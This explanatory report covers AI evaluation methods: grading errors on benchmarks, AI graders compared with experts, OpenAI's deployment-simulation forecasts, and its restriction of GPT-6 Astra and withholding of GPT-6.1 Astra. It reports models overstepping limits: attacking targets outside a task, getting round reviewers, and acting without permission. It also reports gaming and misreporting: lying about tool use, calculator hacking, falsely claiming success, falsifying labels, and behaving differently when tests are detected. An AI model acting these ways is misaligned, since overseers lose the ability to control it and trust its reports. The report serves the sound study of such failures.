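| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |

Experts examined physics benchmark questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. In PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which grade by fixed rules, the grader was at fault in 88 of 130 cases. In UGPhysics and HLE-Physics, which use a language model for at least part of the grading, the grader was at fault in only 7 of 120. This is some evidence for AI graders, since a language model can recognise that two expressions are equal. But the experts didn't check answers the graders had accepted, so an AI grader that passed too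 many wrong answers would still have a low error rate in this comparison.

Replacing the grader would not have fixed the faulty questions and answer keys, which were the main problem on HLE-Physics. One question in CritPt, another expert-written question set, left out a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four.

Programming tests have similar faults. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 software repairs that people had already screened for faults in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That figure doesn't apply to the whole collection, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, but the roughly 82 flawed problems are at least 16 per cent of it.

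### How a faulty key affects training

If a developer uses a faulty answer key only for testing, the model gets a lower score than it deserves. If the developer also trains on the key, the damage depends on what is wrong with it. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80 per cent of the time and gives the key's wrong answer 5 per cent of the time. By the exponential formula given earlier for InstructGPT, with an optimisation pressure (β) of 4, training raises the share of answers that match the key from 5 to 74 per cent and lowers the share of correct answers from 80 to 22 per cent.

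A grader that rejects one way of writing a correct answer does less harm. If the model sometimes uses the form in the answer key, training makes that form more common and the answers remain correct. If it never does, every response gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. A developer who finds a high rate of grading errors therefore needs to know which kind they are before deciding how much to retrain.

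### An AI grader among experts

Business advice has no answer key, so it is a better test of whether an AI grader can replace expert judgement. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 professionals wrote 413 tasks based on decisions they had faced at work in Europe. Each task came with a checklist of five to ten points that a good answer should cover. Two experts graded six leading models' answers to each task, using the checklist, a general rubric and a ranking. One AI grader, DeepSeek v4-Pro, then did the same job.

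The AI grader agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other. Of the 15 possible pairs among six answers, two experts agreed on the order of about 10, while the AI grader and an expert agreed on about 11. (These counts are converted from the study's rank correlations of 0.34 and 0.47, ignoring ties.) The AI grader also ranked the six models in the same overall order as the experts did.

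Its scores were more extreme, however. On the five-point rubric, it gave the best model 4.54 and the worst 2.72, where the experts gave 4.14 and 3.04. This would matter to a developer with a fixed pass mark. If the mark were 4, the experts would pass only Anthropic's Fable 5, but the AI grader would also pass GPT-5.5.

Arnal and colleagues argue that the AI grader's higher agreement is an artefact of its wider range of scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the answers, and the correlation depends only on order. The AI grader may instead have rated the generally stronger models higher more consistently from task to task. It would then agree well with average opinion but miss cases where a weaker model gave the better answer.

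The experts agreed more when the criteria were specific. The correlation between two experts' scores was 0.52 on the checklists and 0.29 on the general rubric. McAleese and colleagues had similarly found that testers agreed more about critiques when they had a description of the bug.

The study is less reliable for comparing people with models. Experts' answers met its standard 92 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the best model. But the people who wrote these 33 answers had also written the questions and checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. They had also rewritten their tasks, after about 30 attempts on average, until an AI system could cover no more than 60 per cent of the checklist. Arnal and colleagues, who work for a company called Sovrano AI, tested only one AI grader, and another might have a different bias.

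### Whether experts notice an AI grader's mistakes

Developers could keep the speed of AI grading and have experts check its scores. *EduPanel*, the study of teaching videos in which experts caught 44 per cent of planted errors, shows how difficult that checking is. An AI grader scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on each of ten qualities. Twelve experts scored the videos independently, then saw the AI grader's scores and reasons and rated how far they agreed with them. The researchers had changed some of the AI grader's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these changes were clear enough to count as errors.

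The experts caught larger errors more often, but still missed many of the largest. They caught 29 per cent of two-point errors and 55 per cent of four-point errors, which turn the lowest possible score into the highest or the reverse. They caught 51 per cent of errors that made a video's score too high and 40 per cent of errors that made it too low. A neutral rating counted as a miss, so the experts may have had doubts about some of the scores they were counted as missing.

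Experts who missed a planted error usually did not move their own score towards it. Experts changed only 21 per cent of their own scores next to planted errors, and about a sixth of those changes moved towards the false score. But they had already committed to a score, and testers who see the AI grader's verdict first may be easier to sway.

The AI grader also noticed things that the experts missed. One video on meiosis, a form of cell division, said that DNA is copied during the first stage of division, but DNA is actually copied before division begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation, but the AI grader caught the mistake.

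After seeing the AI grader's comments, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. The researcher who set the correct scores had also seen those comments, which may have biased those scores towards the AI grader's. Measured against the experts' original scores, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points. No group scored the videos twice without AI help, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The experts also agreed with one another more afterwards, but reading the same comments would have had that effect even if the comments were wrong.

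### Scale and shared blind spots

The strongest argument for AI graders is the time they save. Grading six answers to one EuroExec task took an expert about five hours, and the study used more than 4,000 hours in all. At that rate, adding one more model would take nearly 700 hours. Trębacz and colleagues report that by October 2025 OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. No team of testers could review that many, or label the replayed conversations in OpenAI's later forecasts as quickly as an AI grader. An AI grader also doesn't get tired, and a developer can rerun it on old responses whenever a criterion changes.

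The main argument against AI graders is that their errors may be hard to notice and may all be in the same direction. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes this case about AI agents that do safety research. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test AI graders, but several of its reasons apply to them.

AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't, so a reviewer may not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a goal) and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The model under test can tell from the file name what the researchers are looking for. Training on human approval makes such mistakes even harder to catch, for the reason raised in the disputed persuasion study.

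Copies of one model also share their blind spots. Suppose an AI grader passes 20 per cent of wrong answers. Three graders with that error rate would all pass the same wrong answer less than 1 per cent of the time if their errors were independent, but 20 per cent of the time if their errors were identical. If 15 of those 20 points come from errors that every copy misses, adding more copies will never reduce the rate below 15 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about evidence. Ten studies that rest on one unnoticed assumption are much weaker than ten independent studies. A developer who runs ten safety tests with the same AI grader has a similar problem.

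OpenAI faces this risk because the same underlying model writes code and reviews it. To check for it, Trębacz and colleagues compared how often authors changed their code after a comment from the reviewer. They did so for 46 per cent of comments on code that the model had written alone and 53 per cent of comments on code by people. The team concluded that the reviewer was similarly effective on both, but acknowledged that no clean measurement exists. The comparison misses any bug that the model overlooks both when writing and when reviewing, because such a bug produces no comment. Another of their tests has the same gap, because it used bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed.

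Planted bugs would be a better check, as they were for CriticGPT, because a person knows the bug is there whether or not the model can detect it. But people may not plant the sorts of bugs a model makes. McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were more severe and harder to catch than natural ones, and that CriticGPT learned to ignore some kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

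### What laboratories reported in 2026

Developers describe their tests in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. Bowkis and colleagues cite two from 2026 in which the developer gave a model impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. This method makes grading much easier, because any claim of success must be false, but it can't show how often a model cheats when an honest solution exists.

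Experts still check the answer keys. GPT-5.6 Sol had a published score of 32 per cent on CritPt, a benchmark of 70 challenges. Physicists worked out their own answers to the 56 challenges they could cover, and the model scored 83 per cent against those answers before anyone had corrected the questions. The physicists didn't have the official answers, so they couldn't check directly whether the keys or the grading had been wrong. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 separately reports expert corrections to the same benchmark.

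Anthropic also still surveys its own staff, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a survey of employees who had used the model in their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite this survey as an example of how people's judgement enters a safety assessment. Unlike an AI grader applying a rubric, these employees could report a problem that nobody had written a criterion for.

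## The GPT-5.4 forecast: estimating failure rates from past conversations

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know how often it will fail in use. If testers or an AI grader examine 1,000 responses and find no failures, that result limits how high the failure rate is likely to be, though the model may still fail sometimes.

### How much a clean result rules out

If a model fails with probability p on each response, the chance that n independent responses contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so after n responses with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 1,000 responses, this is 0.3 per cent, or 300 failures per 100,000.

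Most failures of a released model are rarer than that. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured 20 kinds of failure in ChatGPT after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. Nineteen occurred fewer than 300 times per 100,000 responses. One that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 would have about a 30 per cent chance of appearing in 1,000 graded responses. Testers would have to grade about 8,500 responses to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A failure that occurs once in 10 million responses has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million.

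The 3/n rule also requires graders to catch every failure. If they catch only 44 per cent, as the experts in *EduPanel* did with planted errors, the bound after 1,000 clean responses rises from 0.3 to about 0.7 per cent. The responses must be independent, too. If testers grade ten responses to each of 100 prompts, and the prompt alone determines whether the model fails, they effectively have 100 observations and the bound is 3 per cent. The bound applies only to prompts like the ones in the test.

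### Why test scores differ from failure rates in use

Bengio and colleagues call the difference between a model's performance in tests before release and its performance in real use the "evaluation gap". They report that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can also differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats.

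Developers create part of the gap on purpose by choosing test prompts that are likely to make models fail. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts evaluation consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 produced harassing content in response to 21 per cent of the relevant prompts, but in only 0.06 per cent of its responses in ChatGPT. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, help with violent wrongdoing also became more common on the challenging prompts even though it became less common in actual use.

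### Replaying conversations in five steps

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to forecast directly how often a model would fail in use. Their method, deployment simulation, puts an unreleased model into conversations that people have already had with an older one.

1. The researchers draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
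2. The new model writes the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions that an AI grader will use to detect each one. The share of responses the grader flags is the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

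Suppose the new model insults the user in 20 of 200,000 replayed conversations. The forecast is 10 insults per 100,000 responses. If the rate after release is 15 per 100,000, the forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of them came from GPT-5.4. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

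### When OpenAI made the forecast

The team publicly registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The new forecasts are therefore a fair test of the method, though they came too late to inform the launch. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

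The table shows six of the 20 categories, as failures per 100,000 responses.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
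| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation came close on the first three. Its forecast for lying about tools, which more than tripled, was within 5 per cent of the actual rate. It was badly wrong on the other three, predicting that they would become less common when all of them became more common.

### Predicting whether a failure will become more common

Even knowing only whether a problem will grow or shrink helps with a launch decision. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the Challenging Prompts evaluation across three changes of model, using the nine categories that both methods covered, all of them kinds of forbidden content. Where the real rate had changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent), compared with 7 of 13 (54 per cent) for the challenging prompts.

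The two methods' predictions differed in only five of those cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of the five involved extremist content. No model had failed on the challenging prompts in that category, so those prompts couldn't predict a change.

A developer can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5 or more, so the 92 per cent figure overstates how reliable a forecast would have looked at the time. Over all 27 cases, including those where little changed, the simulation got the direction right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. If a developer had acted only on predicted changes of at least 1.5 times, the simulation would have been right about the direction in 10 of 12 cases, based on the paper's rounded rates.

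### The forecast against the assumption of no change

The main registered test compared the simulation with the simplest forecast, which was that each failure would be as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2. The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the count they later observed, then averaged the scores over the 20 categories.

The simulation scored better in 11 categories, but its average was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.6567, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about 66 per cent of the time.

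A few common failures largely decided the average error. The simulation was much more accurate than the assumption of no change on lying about tools, but less accurate by about as much on fabricated facts. It also did worse on calculator hacking, which made its average error the larger of the two. The simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that had changed less. The method is therefore more useful for spotting a change than for refining an estimate that was already good.

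The team found and corrected two mistakes in its comparison, both of which had favoured the simulation. One was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The other had weakened the rates estimated from the challenging prompts. After the corrections, the simulation still beat those estimates in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues say this result doesn't count as confirmation, because they found and corrected the mistakes after seeing the outcomes. The estimates were also a fairly weak baseline, since each came from a line fitted to just three earlier models.

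OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post announcing the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. Both figures are less impressive than they seem, because assuming no change does about as well for GPT-5.4. For that model, the published rates give correlations of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption of no change, and the median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both. The correlations are high because some failures are over 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that separates the rare ones from the common ones will have a high correlation.

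### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for information. A user might ask for the total cost of several purchases and see what looks like a web search, when the model only added up the prices. Williams and colleagues class this as reward hacking. The total may well be correct, so a tester who checks only the answer could miss the problem.

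The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that release with conversations from GPT-5, their automated audit found it, so OpenAI could have discovered the problem before launch. The GPT-5 conversations contained the kinds of request that led GPT-5.1 to produce the behaviour, even though the behaviour itself didn't appear in them. A developer who tests only for known failures could easily miss a problem like this.

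This is one success in a retrospective test of a fairly common failure. For GPT-5.4, the researchers audited the real conversations after release and found no new kind of misbehaviour. How much that rules out depends on how sensitive the audit was. The team assumed that it would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. Under those assumptions, the bound is about 20/n instead of 3/n, which is 2.9 per 100,000 for 700,000 conversations.

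Finding a behaviour is easier than predicting its rate. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer who relied on the forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but its rate more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated conditions differ from the real product, or because people use the new model differently. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed real GPT-5.4 conversations, using GPT-5.4 to generate the new responses. The model and the users' requests were then the same as in real use so, apart from chance, any remaining difference in the failure rate must come from the simulated conditions.

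Suppose a forecast based on old conversations is 10 per 100,000, the replay of the new model's own conversations gives 12, and the actual rate is 30. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the simulated conditions for a factor of 2.5, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 3. In other cases, one error can raise the forecast while the other lowers it, and they partly cancel.

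For GPT-5.4, the simulated conditions caused most of the largest forecast errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If the simulation had been perfect, no category's estimate would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate responses and the software that runs ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this difference. Tool results are harder to reproduce, because a web search may return something different a month later.

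Conversations also change over time. The rate of a typical failure varied more while a single model was in use than it did between models, although OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. The researchers used conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

The Mont Blanc question at the start of this report is about a boiling point and has one right answer, so it looks more like an exam question than most of what people type into a chatbot. A model may be able to tell from such clues that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. If the model then behaves differently, its test results won't reflect how it behaves in use.

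Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested it relied on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

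Simulated conversations were classified as tests 5.1 per cent of the time, slightly less often than real ones. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reply suggests that models become suspicious when a tool returns an error, and that such errors are less common in simulation. If so, this would explain the slightly lower figure.

These results don't apply to every test OpenAI uses. The traditional tests included software repairs, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to provoke scheming, but not the Challenging Prompts evaluation. OpenAI says many of its usual tests come from real conversations and don't have this problem.

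Other researchers have found the same ability in many models. In 2025 Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models on 1,000 records from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises those results as AUROC scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' work. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

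Li and colleagues then tested 12 models on a newer collection of 746 records. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the commercial models, the newest from each company did best. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that larger models were better at detecting tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used the internal activity of six models to distinguish test prompts from real ones, with AUROC above 0.7 for all six.

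Li and colleagues also found that all the models they tested judged Claude's conversations to be more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini models. Having another model rewrite up to the last nine messages did not remove this difference. This complicates forecasting, because a real forecast puts a new model into an older model's conversations. OpenAI's comparison avoided the problem by having GPT-5.2 replay its own conversations. The close match between 5.1 and 5.4 per cent therefore doesn't show that conversations replayed with a new model would look equally natural.

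### What recognition says about behaviour

A model that can identify a test when asked may never consider the question otherwise. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on how often models recognise tests unprompted, provided the models answer honestly. The reasoning a model writes before responding gives a lower limit, because the model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

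By this stricter measure, awareness is much less common. In OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for deception and cheating, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being tested for alignment in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of runs, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. It reasoned more generally about graders or oversight, which OpenAI calls metagaming, in 62 to 76 per cent of test runs and 0.12 per cent of real conversations. Awareness can also grow during training. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of runs with written awareness rose from 20 to 80 per cent.

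A model that recognises a test might behave well because it expects to be graded, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with this awareness changed the model's safety-related behaviour. This shows that awareness can influence behaviour, but not by how much in any particular test. A high recognition rate is a reason to doubt a good result, but it doesn't prove that the model was pretending.

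### Replaying the work of an agent

An agent is much harder to replay than a chat. It may call tools hundreds of times, and each result depends on files and websites that have since changed. A developer also can't safely give an unreleased agent access to live systems, because it might do the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitator could consult the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services. A third model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitator had none of this extra information, and 49.5 per cent of the time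 when the imitator had all of it, about what guessing would produce.

OpenAI has since used the method before a launch. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. It found no case of the most severe kind, in which an action is part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of such cases could still be as high as about one in 18,000 tasks, even if the monitor missed nothing.

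Astra wrote that it might be in a test in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original records. Those records came from a mixture of models, so Astra's higher rate may reflect its own habits more than any fault in the simulation. But the simulated continuations were somewhat easier to spot than in the earlier study, and the judge mistook them for real ones 42.6 per cent of the time. To see whether awareness explained Astra's better behaviour, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had written about being tested, and Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol.

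That check covers only what the models wrote. The monitor also judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the fall in flags could therefore have occurred because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

### Forecasts by outside auditors

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the full GPT-5.4 forecast, because it requires private conversations from before and after the release. But outsiders can replay public conversations. WildChat contains a million conversations that people agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models.

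The WildChat forecasts were still useful, though they were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure, and they were right 63.9 per cent of the time. Outsiders usually can't read a commercial model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

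*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one. WildChat's main weakness is that its conversations are old and short. About two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent were a single greeting. In the six categories most closely connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others.

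Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the grader. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for finding misaligned behaviour. Both methods rated the same model as better in 53 of the 55 possible pairs. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the comparison with o3 as the grader and got almost the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out favouritism.

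### Harms that a replay can miss

The check after release uses the same AI grader as the forecast. If the grader misses half the cases of some failure both times, the forecast and the measured rate will match, but both will be half the true rate. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but a successful forecast is not further evidence that they are accurate. Several of the graders also depend on reading the model's reasoning, so they would stop working if future models reasoned less openly.

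A replay covers only one response. The earlier responses in each conversation came from the old model, so the simulation can't show how the new model might lead a user astray over several turns. This may have contributed to the poor forecast for emotional reliance, which rose from 12.6 to 32.1 cases per 100,000. It can't fully explain the error, because the forecast was off by a factor of 3 and differences in the conversations never accounted for more than a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates.

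Old conversations also can't contain uses that people haven't thought of yet. The GPT-5 releases were fairly similar products, but if a new model can run a business or control a laboratory, people will ask it for things that no earlier user asked, and the forecast won't cover how it responds to them.

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. To measure rarer harms, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose that a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, always in the 1 per cent that concern one dangerous subject. A random sample of a million conversations would contain 0.1 failures on average, while a million conversations on that subject would contain 10. The researchers would divide the measured rate by 100 to get the rate over all conversations.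 This works only if they know which subject is dangerous, and they still need red teamers to find that out.

### A developer's forecast of its own model

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a position paper, argues that developers can't ensure safety by evaluating themselves, because they have a commercial interest in releasing their models. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) makes the milder argument that developers must also monitor models after release to detect harms as they emerge.

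Deployment simulation partly answers the objection about commercial interest, because a developer that publishes a failure rate in advance can be proved wrong. OpenAI registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly, then reported that they had failed their main test and that one was wrong by a factor of 21. A company that wanted only favourable results could have left out the comparison with a forecast of no change. But OpenAI also chose the categories, ran the grader and counted the failures, in conversations that nobody else can see. An outside body could repeat the count with its own graders if it had access to a sample of those conversations.

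## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: limiting or withholding a release

A forecast or test protects people only if its result can change what the developer does. In September 2026 OpenAI acted on test results twice. It released GPT-6 Astra but limited access to the model's strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group. Less than four weeks later it shelved the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks.

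### A model too capable for an open launch

On 7 August, a month before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model and would pause internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had concluded that the model reached the critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach that level. It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

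Astra scored 100 per cent on an existing benchmark of such attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the material might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led sessions, it also broke through the defences of a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system.

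OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users within days. Only a group of "alpha testers" could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

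For everyone else, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. These prompts were deliberately hard to refuse, so the 8.5 per cent failure rate doesn't predict how often Astra would fail in ordinary use. But if each attempt had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also adds separate filters and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

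### Good results at OpenAI, mixed results outside

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that, besides guarding against malicious users, OpenAI wanted to stop the model from taking unauthorised actions by itself. The table shows some of the company's tests for such actions. OpenAI ran them without the safeguards that protect its public products.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
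|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or a denied request | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked planted targets outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI wrote the first two tests after Astra finished training, so the model could not have practised on them. For the planted targets, OpenAI used the hardest problems from the benchmark its agents had been attempting when they broke into another company in July. OpenAI has published other figures for Sol on what appears to be the same test, 56 per cent in *Path to Astra* and 48 per cent in the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and both report a score of zero for Astra.

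Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that a result of zero does not show that Astra would respect every limit in other settings. The UK's AI Security Institute had already found a setting in which it had not done so. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. Other language models simulated every tool, so nothing real was at risk.

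Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by inventing false identities to win software developers' trust. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out such simulated attacks. OpenAI's tests had found Sol more likely to do so.

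The institute could also read Astra's written reasoning, in which the model often considered that the environment might be fake. If Astra attacks only when it recognises a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. The institute was still testing this when OpenAI published the system card.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra, and on two of those days it could read the model's reasoning in high-volume tests. In a simulated research project, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, as it did Sol, it would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification. At one high setting for reasoning effort, in 41 per cent of samples, Astra wrote that it was being evaluated. Apollo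 concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

Transformer, an AI publication, also raised the concern that Astra might be behaving well in order to pass. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that some of the improved behaviour could be a warning sign. OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks only partly answers this objection, because its check for awareness covered only what the models wrote.

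### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has confirmed that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" and also fell short in how it told users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

The further details come from a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September and from outlets that repeated it. The October launch date also comes from the Journal. According to these reports, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had or had not done. The reports give no failure rates or pass mark, so outsiders can't judge how far short the model fell. They also don't specify whether human testers or automated graders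 found the faults.

GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", or giving up before a task was complete, and that Jain described the balance between persistence and restraint as difficult. Suppose an agent repairing a program can't open a folder it needs. An impatient user may call it lazy if it stops to ask, and may be delighted if it finds another way in, unless somebody locked the folder on purpose. A tester who checks only whether the program now works will give a higher grade to an agent that bypassed the lock than to one that stopped to ask.

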